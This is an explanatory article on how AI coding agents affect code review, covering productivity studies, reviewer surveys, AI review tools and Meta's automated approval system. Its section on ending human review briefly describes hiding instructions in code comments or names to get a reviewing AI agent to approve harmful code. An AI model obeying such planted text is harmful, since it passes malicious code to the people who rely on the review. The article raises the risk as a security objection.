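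Slower review probably cancels part of the gain from faster writing, but not all of it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), in which two Harvard economists followed work at several hundred companies from the first line of code to the finished task. In August they found no significant rise in finished work after firms adopted coding agents, but in November they reportedly found a modest one.

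### How Chen and Stratton measured the gain

The records belong to Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events, such as commits, finished tasks and calendar meetings, from about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish also records when firms use GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

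Chen and Stratton measured code by counting lines added, commits and pull requests. They measured finished work by counting resolved "issues" and completed "epics" in Jira, a program teams use to list their tasks. An issue is a single task, such as adding the date filter, and a team resolves it once the code for it is running in the product. An epic is a larger piece of work, such as a whole set of new sales reports.

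The study compared firms that adopted agents at different times, because a plain before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of agents with everything else that changed in those years. Suppose firms A and B each open 100 pull requests a month. A adopts agents in March and opens 135 a month by the summer. B doesn't adopt agents until the autumn, but its count still rises to 110 by then. B's extra 10 presumably reflect a busy year, so the estimated effect of agents at A is 25 pull requests a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and the "staggered" version uses many firms with many adoption dates.

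The estimate is right only if A would also have reached 110 without agents. Chen and Stratton think this kind of assumption is reasonable because the time a firm takes to buy such tools plausibly has little to do with how fast it is growing. The firm first has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a small trial. The assumption would fail if A bought agents because it was about to start a large product. Some of the 25 extra requests would then come from the product, and the new code might not show up as finished work for a year. This possibility remains because nobody assigned agents to firms at random, the way METR assigned tasks in its trial.

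The comparison is also between firms, not individual developers. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the day a firm began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Some developers may already have been using AI through their own accounts, and others may never have opened the tool they were given. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on a developer who starts using an agent. The economists say uneven take-up probably explains why their estimates are at the low end of those in research on coding productivity.

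### The August and November versions

The November figures below are second-hand, taken from a summary by the programmer and author Chris Woodruff in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| | August 2026 | November 2026, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
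| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

Agents made much more difference to coding than the earlier completion and chat tools did. In the August version, the earlier tools raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant.

The August estimate for resolved issues was small and positive, and the data were compatible with a gain of up to 12%, so "no significant change" doesn't mean that nothing changed. Several headlines went further. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) and Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) both appeared on 12 October, so they describe the older version, but "not more software" is too strong even for that version.

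The newer estimate, 13.7%, is just inside the range that the August version had ruled out. The added months, April to August 2026, may include better models and teams that had learned to work with them. The set of firms also changed, which could explain some of the difference. The result is borderline and needs confirmation, because chance could still fairly easily have produced it. If it is right, finished work grew a little over a third as much as pull requests did.

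### Why a few more requests can cause long delays

Waiting times rise slowly while reviewers have time to spare and very fast once they are nearly full. The following illustration is not from Chen and Stratton. A team can review 10 pull requests a day on average and receives 7. Requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, so they sometimes bunch up. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to the end of the review, in days, is:

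`time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)`

With 7 requests a day, the average time is 0.33 days. If requests increase by 23%, the August estimate for agents, 8.61 arrive each day and the average time rises to 0.72 days. The time more than doubles because the team's spare capacity falls from 3 requests a day to 1.39.

| Illustration | Requests a day | Capacity a day | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 7 | 10 | 0.33 days |
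| 23% more requests | 8.61 | 10 | 0.72 days |
| 23% more requests, each taking 10% longer to review | 8.61 | 9.09 | 2.08 days |
| 23% more requests, with 20% more reviewing capacity | 8.61 | 12 | 0.29 days |

A longer wait doesn't by itself cancel the gain. In the second row the team still finishes 8.61 requests a day, 23% more than before, though each one arrives later. The gain disappears only if requests come in faster than the team can review them, or if the delay changes what people do. For example, authors may abandon stale requests, or developers may spend writing time on reviews.

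In the November results, Woodruff reports that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, with the wait for a reviewer up 59.9% and active review up 58.5%. The economists presumably estimated each figure separately, since the total grew by less than either part. The delay alone can't explain why pull requests rose by 35.7% but resolved issues rose by only 13.7%.

With 35.7% more requests, the imaginary team would receive 9.5 a day, and the average time would increase sixfold, to 2 days. The increase at the firms may have been much smaller because their reviewers started with more spare time. If the imaginary team had started with 5 requests a day instead of 7, the formula would give an increase of about 56%, almost exactly what the firms experienced.

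Real firms can also move people to where the work is. According to Woodruff, the economists estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. Whether this saves time overall depends on how a firm divided its work before. If these are percentages of hours, a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 5 reviewing (again, invented numbers) would now spend about 15.5 and 7.2. Coding would take 4.5 hours less and reviewing 2.2 hours more, so the developer would still save time. A team that already spent more than about half as long reviewing as coding would lose time. So review can cancel the gain by taking up reviewers' hours as well as by making code wait.

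Firms can't move just anyone into review. In the November version, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff seems to compare this with 17.2% for reviewers picked at random, but his wording is unclear, and 17.2% is also the remaining share of reviews. Either way, a newly hired engineer adds little review capacity until they have learned the system. Rules about who may approve changes can restrict review even more. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which its publisher labels AI-generated, cites a junior engineer from the economists' interviews. Only one senior colleague could approve changes on the project, and that colleague looked at the junior's work about once a week.

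AI review tools haven't removed the review bottleneck so far. Newman and colleagues found that 79.1% of the firms they studied had adopted these tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. They found no link between using the tools and having less trouble keeping up with reviews.

### More requests or worse drafts?

Review could slow down because there are more pull requests or because each one needs more work. A manager can add reviewers to help with volume, but if the drafts have become worse, it may be more efficient to have authors check them properly before review.

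The growth in volume was counted directly, but the evidence for worse drafts is less direct. In the simple queue, more requests lengthen the wait before a review begins but not the review itself. Yet active reviews took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose by 38.6% in the November version, and the August version reports that a larger share of changes needed revision. According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled, while the size of pull requests stayed flat.

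The headline numbers support the claim about size. If lines of code rise by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grows by about 6%, and the August figures give the same increase. Larger pull requests were therefore not the main reason reviews took longer at these firms.

Chen and Stratton include both causes in their model of software production. AI lets a worker produce more code and also changes its quality, and poorer code needs more review before it can become finished software. The third row of the queue table shows why the two together cause such long delays. If the team still received 7 requests a day, reviews that take 10% longer would add only about 0.14 days to the average time. With 8.61 requests a day, they add well over a day.

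Other explanations fit the same evidence. Reviewers may look harder at code they believe an agent wrote, even if it is no worse. Active review time may include hours when the author was revising the code or busy with something else, and AI review tools can add comments. Some firms also tightened their rules. One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code, which slows review regardless of the code's quality.

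Kraishan found that agents' pull requests in popular open-source repositories needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones. The agents' drafts may still have been worse, since reviewers may have had the faults fixed before the merge. Developers may also have given the agents small, well-specified tasks.

### Bugs and jobs

Bug reports per developer showed no significant change, and the estimate was a slight decrease. Bugs should have increased if reviewers were approving code without checking it carefully. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams do this, but he withdrew the claim after reading the November version. He concludes that review is slow because reviewers catch poor code and send it back. That is a reasonable interpretation, though bug reports also depend on how diligently people file them.

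A firm that finished the same work with far fewer people would be more productive even though its output stayed flat. The employment results help to rule this out. For agents, the August version rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of active engineers. If a firm lost 13.8% of its engineers and resolved as many issues as before, each remaining engineer would be resolving 16% more. The study gives no sign that this happened, but it can't exclude it.

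### Larger requests at Meta

Meta's records show a heavier load on reviewers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that monthly changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that growth to agentic AI. The number of lines of code per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%. If both increases applied to the same changes, each developer would be submitting about three times as much code. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

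These figures compare one year with the previous one and include no other firms to show what would have happened anyway. They also describe the load on reviewers, not how much more finished work Meta produced. Meta presents them as the reason it now lets software approve some low-risk changes.

Pull requests have also grown in other datasets. In DX's data, the median pull request grew by 64%, according to Houck's *What are code reviews even for?* (2026). *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 records from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams with high AI adoption had pull requests that were 154% larger. Those teams merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, while review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%.

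The flat size in the Harvard study is therefore not a general rule. The sources probably disagree partly because they compare different groups. Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm that adopts agents, including people who barely use them, while Faros looks at the teams that use AI most, which may differ from other teams in many ways. But wherever these sources measure both, code grows faster than the work it was meant to finish.

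### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the code further, to the point where users can install it. The study combined public GitHub activity from more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports its main result as much more code but not a matching increase in new software.

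Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Someone from the previous year is less likely to have been using a similar tool privately. But other changes between the two years can look like effects of AI. The researchers found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

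The table shows output after adopting code completion, supervised agents and autonomous agents, as a multiple of output without them.

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The usual summary compares 180% more commits with 30% more releases, which makes the tools look slightly worse than it should. The 180% includes agents that work alone. As Eastwood explains, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software. Without them, commits rise by 140%, which is a better figure to compare with the 30%.

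The table is also limited evidence about code review, because much of the drop, from 17.3 to 2.5, happens before there is a pull request for a colleague to review. Generated code may be wordier, and developers throw much of it away. Review could account for some of the later drop from 2.5 to 1.3, but so could testing, or a team releasing once a month regardless of how much code it has.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the incoming output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of:

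`[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ`

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on incoming code, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The estimated σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If we set θ to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the incoming code raises the stage's output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, and any further gain would have to come from more or faster human work.

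The researchers derived the estimate of 0.25 from the same shrinking gains, so it doesn't independently confirm that people are the bottleneck. Wordy code or fixed release dates would also produce a low estimate. The formula also holds human effort constant, whereas the firms in the Harvard study moved people into review.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025 the number has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly in Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces. Either the additional applications aren't very good or people need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. Code review can't explain the lack of growth in use, because these applications had already been released.

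Quartz (2026) adds that some of the gap may close with time, because code written today may reach users months later and agents that work alone only became widely available in mid-2025. It also objects that the study leaves out software that companies build for their own use. The Harvard study covers companies' private work, so it is the better guide for most professional developers.

### What issue counts leave out

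The Harvard study's conclusion depends on resolved issues being a fair measure of output. An issue can be a spelling correction or a month of work, but each counts as one. If agents led teams to put more work into each issue, output could grow while the count stayed flat. Chen and Stratton checked this by using machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change after adoption.

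That check is good, but it misses useful work that nobody entered as an issue. Developers in the Microsoft survey wanted agents to clean up old code in small pull requests. These clean-ups raise the pull request count but often have no issue. Some of the gap between code and finished work may therefore be maintenance that teams used to postpone. Some may also be code that nobody needed, and the counts look the same either way.

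Steps other than review can also delay an issue. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release processes. It cites records from the company CircleCI showing heavy activity on separate branches but flat or falling activity on the main version of the code. The longer approval times in the Harvard study are direct evidence that review slowed down, but they don't show how much of the missing output is due to review.

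Woodruff also suspects that the firms in the data, which pay to analyse their engineering, are more disciplined than most, so review at other firms may have become careless instead of slow. Jellyfish supplied the data and has an interest in the subject, but it checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

### Two simulated futures

The November version ends with a simulation of the next five years, in which slow review limits the gain from faster writing but doesn't cancel it. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

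The gap between the two numbers depends on the assumption that review limits output. If review became four times as fast, a company would probably run into another limit, such as deciding what to build or finding people who want to use it, as the makers of the new applications did. The 341.4% is better read as a sign of how much the model's result depends on review than as a forecast.

The simulation also doesn't show how much checking a firm could safely drop. Woodruff points out that the study has no data on production outages, and that approval times would fall whether reviewers understood changes faster or the firm let more of them through. A manager who sees only approval times can't tell which has happened until something breaks.

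## What has changed for reviewers, and what lightens their load?

Approval times can't show what reviewers do differently now, so Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590 others at an unnamed multinational company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. Most respondents said they now pay more attention to design and intent, and most find review more draining than before. They like using AI for review, but those who use it have no less trouble keeping up. The remedy they rated highest is for code authors to check their changes properly before requesting review.

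### What reviewers at one company report

The researchers emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on code, and about 9% responded between 29 July and 21 August 2026. The median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week. Most questions went to only part of the sample, and only people who had worked professionally before AI-written code became common answered the questions about change. That left 322 people for the statements in this table.

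| Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Authors take my comments less personally | 31% | 12% |
| Review drains me more | 56% | 24% |
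| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |

The shift towards design has two causes. AI tools can remove small faults before a person looks at the code, which leaves the reviewer free to think about larger questions. The second cause is less welcome, because a reviewer with too many large requests can't read every line. "I need to pick what I'll focus on," said one interviewee. The 71% describes where reviewers look, and this shift may have made reviews better or worse.

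The researchers also asked how often reviewers run into particular problems, and whether this happens more or less often than before.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer feels pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
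| The description lacks necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code is subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The code duplicates existing functions | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The author's reasoning is missing | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| The author can't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

The increase in duplicated functions is borderline and could be due to chance. Missing reasoning is common, but there is no sign that it has become more common.

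Far more reviewers said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer than said it had become more common, even though interviewees still complained that generated descriptions leave out the reason for a change. Some suggested that more requests now have a proper description at all, which would explain both findings. However, authors have clearly become worse at explaining their changes when someone asks.

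These accounts all depend on people's memories of how review used to be, and some of the complaints may be irritation. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, calls "AI slop" the new "I didn't like it" and wonders how much of the complaining is just grumpiness.

Interviewees were also more negative than survey respondents. They said that authors now repeat mistakes and mishandle comments more often, while more survey respondents said these problems had become rarer than more common. Newman and colleagues chose most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads, and one of the two repositories they recruited from contains a lot of old code, where agents do worse. The interviews are therefore useful for understanding how the burden arises, but not for estimating how common it is.

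### How work moves from the author to the reviewer

An author who hasn't read the agent's code can't answer questions about it. One interviewee asks authors why they did something a certain way and is told, "AI just did this and I left it like that." The reviewer then has to do the author's self-check as well as the review. Another interviewee tried to coach an author's agent through review comments while the author only passed messages along, but the agent still couldn't make the change properly.

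Reviewers have also lost the useful shortcut of reading a reliable colleague's changes less closely than a beginner's. A colleague's reputation is much less informative if nobody knows how much of the change that colleague has read. One reviewer now checks every request as closely as an intern's code.

Some of the design work has moved into review too. Agents can produce a working version so quickly that authors often skip the design discussion they would once have had first. Suppose the author of the date filter never mentions time zones to anyone, and the agent builds the whole feature around the customer's local time. A colleague could have corrected the plan in two minutes, but now the reviewer has to find the problem in finished code and ask for most of it to change. One engineering manager combines design and code in a single request to save time, but tells the team that the design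 document is the part that matters.

Pull requests have also become larger and more numerous. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 67% of respondents said they had grown, and half said each developer now opens at least 25% more of them. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored that survey, but Newman and colleagues found much the same. Among their respondents, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Colleagues waiting for a decision add to the pressure. One interviewee said of them, "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

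Tired reviewers with long queues read less carefully. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understand the intent of that code without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. One Microsoft interviewee described an agent's fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed only after the merge.

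Public records lend these accounts some support. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories and finds that 62% of approvals contain no words. In the same repositories, that share has risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat between 2019 and 2022. A silent approval can still follow a careful reading, and Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a tool that quizzes people on the changes they approve. The report also finds, more tellingly, that by its measure changes of more than 1,000 lines get about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones.

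### Duplicated code and mild reactions

People who copy code usually leave it nearly identical, so tools that compare text can find the copies. A model is more likely to write the same logic again with different names and structure. Suppose the company's codebase already has a function that returns the start and end of a head-office day, and the agent building the date filter writes its own. Both work, but if finance later changes when its day ends, a developer may update one function and never learn about the other.

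Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, devised a way to measure this kind of duplication. For each pull request, they collected the functions it added, leaving out any that had only moved or changed name, and all the functions that already existed. A model converted every function into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that code with a similar purpose gets similar numbers. They then compared each new function with every existing one and kept only the closest match in the whole request:

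`score = the largest value of cos(v(f), v(g)), over all new functions f and existing functions g`

The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If a request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the request scores 0.9. Huang and colleagues chose the maximum because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later.

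Across 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, the average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. Lines added and code complexity barely differed between the two groups, so those common measures would not have revealed the gap.

The agents' average is 1.87 times as high, but this doesn't mean they produced 1.87 times as many duplicates. Most of the difference was in scores between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may only resemble each other. The measure also tends to give higher scores to requests that add more functions, because each function is another chance of a close match. The researchers report no adjustment for this. The result comes from a single project.

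Reviewers didn't seem to mind agents' code. Huang and colleagues used a model to sort the review comments on 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects into six emotions or "neutral". Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' requests were relatively more often classified as neutral, joyful or sad, and less often as angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised, than comments on people's requests. The researchers conclude that reviewers have a blind spot because plausible-looking code makes them less watchful.

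The study gives a reason to look for duplicates during review, but it doesn't establish that reviewers overlook them. A reviewer who writes "we already have a function for this" has caught the duplication, yet the comment would probably count as neutral. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with a machine. The study didn't check whether the requests with the most duplication got the mildest comments.

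Why agents would duplicate more code is also unclear. One explanation is that an agent sees only part of a large codebase. If so, reviewers should have to point to code outside the change more often as the codebase grows, and the increase should be steeper for agents than for people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports an increase for people's pull requests too, and only weak evidence that the increase is steeper for agents. That evidence depends on the choice of statistical model. Over half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened, so that developer may already have supplied what the agent missed.

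### AI review

Reviewers can use the same kind of tool that caused their backlog. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on the site. At Microsoft, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. They used it most often to understand a change (79%). Fewer had it draft comments and chose which to post (46%), or let it post comments automatically (23%).

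Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made it worse. For speed, 68% said AI had helped and 11% said it had slowed them down. These ratings are some evidence that AI helps, but the developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Newman and colleagues then checked whether people who used AI for review found it easier to keep up. None of their four measures of use and exposure was associated with less reported difficulty. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (r = 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

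This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because the people with the most to review have the strongest reason to adopt it. Suppose Ana gets 10 requests a week and spends half an hour on each without AI, five hours in all. Ben gets 30 requests, which would take him 15 hours, so he uses AI to cut each review to 20 minutes. He still spends ten hours a week on review and complains more than Ana does. A survey comparing the two would make AI look harmful, even though it saves Ben five hours a week.

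The interviews suggest that some developers use AI to cope with heavy review loads. One built a review agent after realising that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews." But the survey can't show that AI review reduces the load. Checking its comments takes time, and code authors may use any time saved to send more review requests.

More than half of respondents (54%) said AI comments missed something important at least half the time, and 53% said the comments were too long or complex that often. Respondents also worried that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient, with 46% feeling this at least half the time. To get better comments, 55% had used several passes or several agents on one request, or had seen others do so, and 55% had added their team's expectations to the instructions.

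AI review tools may also comment on the wrong things. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 comments from Meta's AI reviewer with human comments that had led developers to change their code. The AI reviewer commented too much on style and good practice and too little on correctness, security and performance.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote. A second pass can catch slips, but the review, like an agent's own tests, may rest on the same wrong assumption as the code. An analyst Kerner interviewed would use AI for review, but would not leave the final decision to the agent that wrote the code.

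### Better-prepared changes

Newman and colleagues also asked which other measures helped. Some of the answers are in this table.

| Measure | Have used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting authors to review their own change first | 41% | 27% |
| Telling reviewers more about the intent and the decisions made | 36% | 26% |
| Documenting unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
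| Having management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Requesting review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| Blocking changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Assigning more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

These are opinions about what helps, and nobody measured whether the steps shortened queues or caught more mistakes. The ranking still makes sense, because the two most popular steps address the problem of authors who don't know their own code, which came up in the interviews. They also leave the work with the person who can do it most easily. The date filter's author knows what the manager asked for, while a reviewer has to reconstruct it.

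Authors can use AI for this check too. One engineering manager asks everyone to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then runs the agent again to see whether they did. Cate tried to work out what an automatic gate would need to check before a pull request goes to a human reviewer. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, writes that without evidence that a change works, "you're just moving work downstream," and asks for evidence such as tests and a manual check.

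The old advice to submit smaller changes has become more useful. An author could submit the query behind the date filter separately from the two boxes on the page, so that the reviewer can concentrate on the lines that handle midnight. But splitting a change creates more requests, each with its own wait and interruptions. Splitting helps most when each part makes sense on its own.

Writing down what a team knows can prevent repeated mistakes. If the instructions that agents read include the rule about head-office time, both the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it can apply the rule. But someone has to maintain those instructions. One interviewee found that agents enforced old decisions more strictly than anyone had intended.

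Assigning more hours to review was less popular, perhaps because reviewers already spend so many. Six to ten hours is 15–25% of a 40-hour week. Houck cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review.

### An experiment with task contracts

Before the agent starts on a change, authors can also spell out what it must report. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) tested this on a program of about 600 lines with ten tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a missing test. In some runs, the agent got an ordinary request like one a competent colleague would write. In others, it got a contract that set out the goal, the files it could change, the tests to run and the evidence to return. Two Claude models did the tasks in 64 runs, four of which used a stricter contract with a fixed report template.

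The contracts made no difference to correctness, because every run passed tests that the agent had never seen. No agent changed a file it shouldn't have. The tasks were too easy to show whether a contract prevents mistakes.

Three reviewers then scored each run without knowing its condition, producing 192 reviews. In the 30 matched pairs, the average score for sufficient evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, improving in 22 pairs and falling in none. The share of reports that listed the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. Agents listed remaining risks every time the template required it and never otherwise. Runs with contracts used 13% more tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 38% longer, or about 12 seconds.

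However, the reviewers in Schmalbach's experiment were also Claude models. The result is also a little circular, because the contract demanded evidence and the reviewers then gave marks for it. They were hardly more likely to accept work done under the contract. The reports were also more than twice as long, which developers who complain about long generated descriptions might not welcome. Schmalbach didn't measure review time, so the experiment shows that agents supply evidence when asked, but not whether this saves human reviewers any effort.

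### Directing attention by risk

Reviewers who can't read everything closely have to choose what to focus on. At Microsoft, 57% had become more selective about what they look at within a change, and 36% adjusted their attention to its risk. Choosing well is difficult. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a deeper look, and 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread. In the same survey, 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

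Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, suggests sorting changes by how they could fail, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments, access rules, database structure and interfaces that other teams use would go to an engineer who owns that area.

The system that Maddila and colleagues built at Meta points reviewers to the few parts of a change that most need reading and looks for mismatches between the developer's request and the result. One model infers the developer's purpose from the conversation with the agent, another describes the finished code without seeing that conversation, and a third compares the two. The system could detect that a developer asked for head-office time and got something else, but not if the developer never mentioned the rule. In the rollout, mismatch scores fell by an additional 5.76 points, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100, which is modest. Newman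 and colleagues warn that highlighting parts of a change can make reviewers worse at finding defects elsewhere.

Meta goes further with RADAR, the system that approves some low-risk changes without a human reviewer. As Adams and colleagues describe it, rules first exclude sensitive code, and a model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. A change written by a person normally qualifies only if it ranks among the safest 5%, but for automated tasks with a good record the limit can be the safest 50%. A language model then reads the code and must rate it safe with high confidence. If any check fails, a person reviews the change. Approved changes from bots wait before they merge so that a person can still reject them, which is level 4 on the autonomy scale.

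RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The merged changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Lower rates are expected because RADAR picks the safest changes and leaves the dangerous ones in the comparison group. The figures show that Meta can identify a large number of changes that rarely cause trouble. To learn whether human review would have made those changes safer, Meta would have to compare them with equally risky changes that people reviewed.

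The time savings are harder to interpret. The median time in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. They presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

### Should people stop reviewing code?

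Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace mandatory human review. He says they can already do everything review is for. They can search for defects using the whole codebase and its history, enforce conventions, and explain each change to anyone who wants to learn about it. He also argues that human review of agent code gives false assurance, because tired reviewers approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and the review queue grows as agents improve. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time on review, and he thinks the mistakes that only they would catch no longer justify that time.

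StrongDM has acted on similar ideas by forbidding human review of its agents' code, and Newman and colleagues report that OpenAI has also built software with little or no human involvement. Cate points out that this suits teams starting from scratch, while most teams have a codebase that people and agents change together.

OWASP and Debian require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a responsible person. The security objection is serious because someone could hide instructions in a comment or a name that get a reviewing agent to approve harmful code, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. He also accepts that an agent may miss the same weaknesses it tends to write, and proposes using several independent agents and specialised security models.

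The other main objection is that a team needs people who understand its code. Some Microsoft interviewees didn't want to automate review fully because reviewing is how they keep track of the product. Monperrus proposes that agents generate explanations, but an explanation helps only if someone reads it, and many people read because they have to review. He admits that teams would lose informal conversation and would need pair programming or mentoring to replace it.

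The evidence doesn't support the strong form of his case. He presents no new data, and the studies he cites on AI review are mostly several years old. He is right that human reviewers miss many deep bugs, as the review comments Bacchelli and Bird studied at Microsoft suggest. But the number of bug reports stayed flat in the Harvard study, which suggests that human review is more than a formality.

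The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and code whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last exception could cover much ordinary work, including the date filter if nobody has written down the rule about head-office time. It is also the hardest to apply, because neither an agent nor a risk score can easily detect that a rule is missing. Meta's results are good evidence for dropping human review of dead-code removal and similar chores, but they provide little evidence about features like the date filter.

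Responsibility is unsettled too. When the LeadDev survey asked who is responsible for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% of respondents named the person who requested it and 14% named the person who approved it. CodeRabbit, which has an obvious interest in AI review, already ships most of its low-risk changes without a human reviewer and records the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves.

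## Does the boundary move as models improve?

Meta and CodeRabbit already let software approve changes that a person would once have reviewed, so the division of work between people and models isn't fixed. It's less clear why it changes. Developers may keep a task because models do it badly, or because they identify with it or are responsible for the result.

If ability sets the boundary, developers should hand over more work as models improve, until they keep only what models can't do well. If identity and accountability set it, developers should keep some tasks even after models become good at them. Choudhuri and colleagues make the second prediction in *To Copilot and Beyond*. They consider the limit "unlikely to move simply because models improve", since developers set it even for tasks they accepted AI could plausibly handle. But their survey asked people only once, in July 2025, so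 it couldn't test whether the limit moves.

The useful evidence comes from tasks that developers think a model now does well. A general rise in delegation fits both explanations, since both allow most work to move. Developers keeping some tasks also fits both, since models still do some things badly. A good study would ask the same developers about the same tasks after each major model release, including how well the model would do each task, whether they still do it themselves, and why. If developers rated a model's pull request descriptions 3 out of 10 one year and 9 the next, but went on writing their own, the model's ability couldn't be the main reason. The published measurements are much cruder than this.

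### Delegated work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and recalled using it in 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only light oversight. Respondents weren't anonymous and were assessing their employer's product, so their answers are more likely to be too generous than too harsh.

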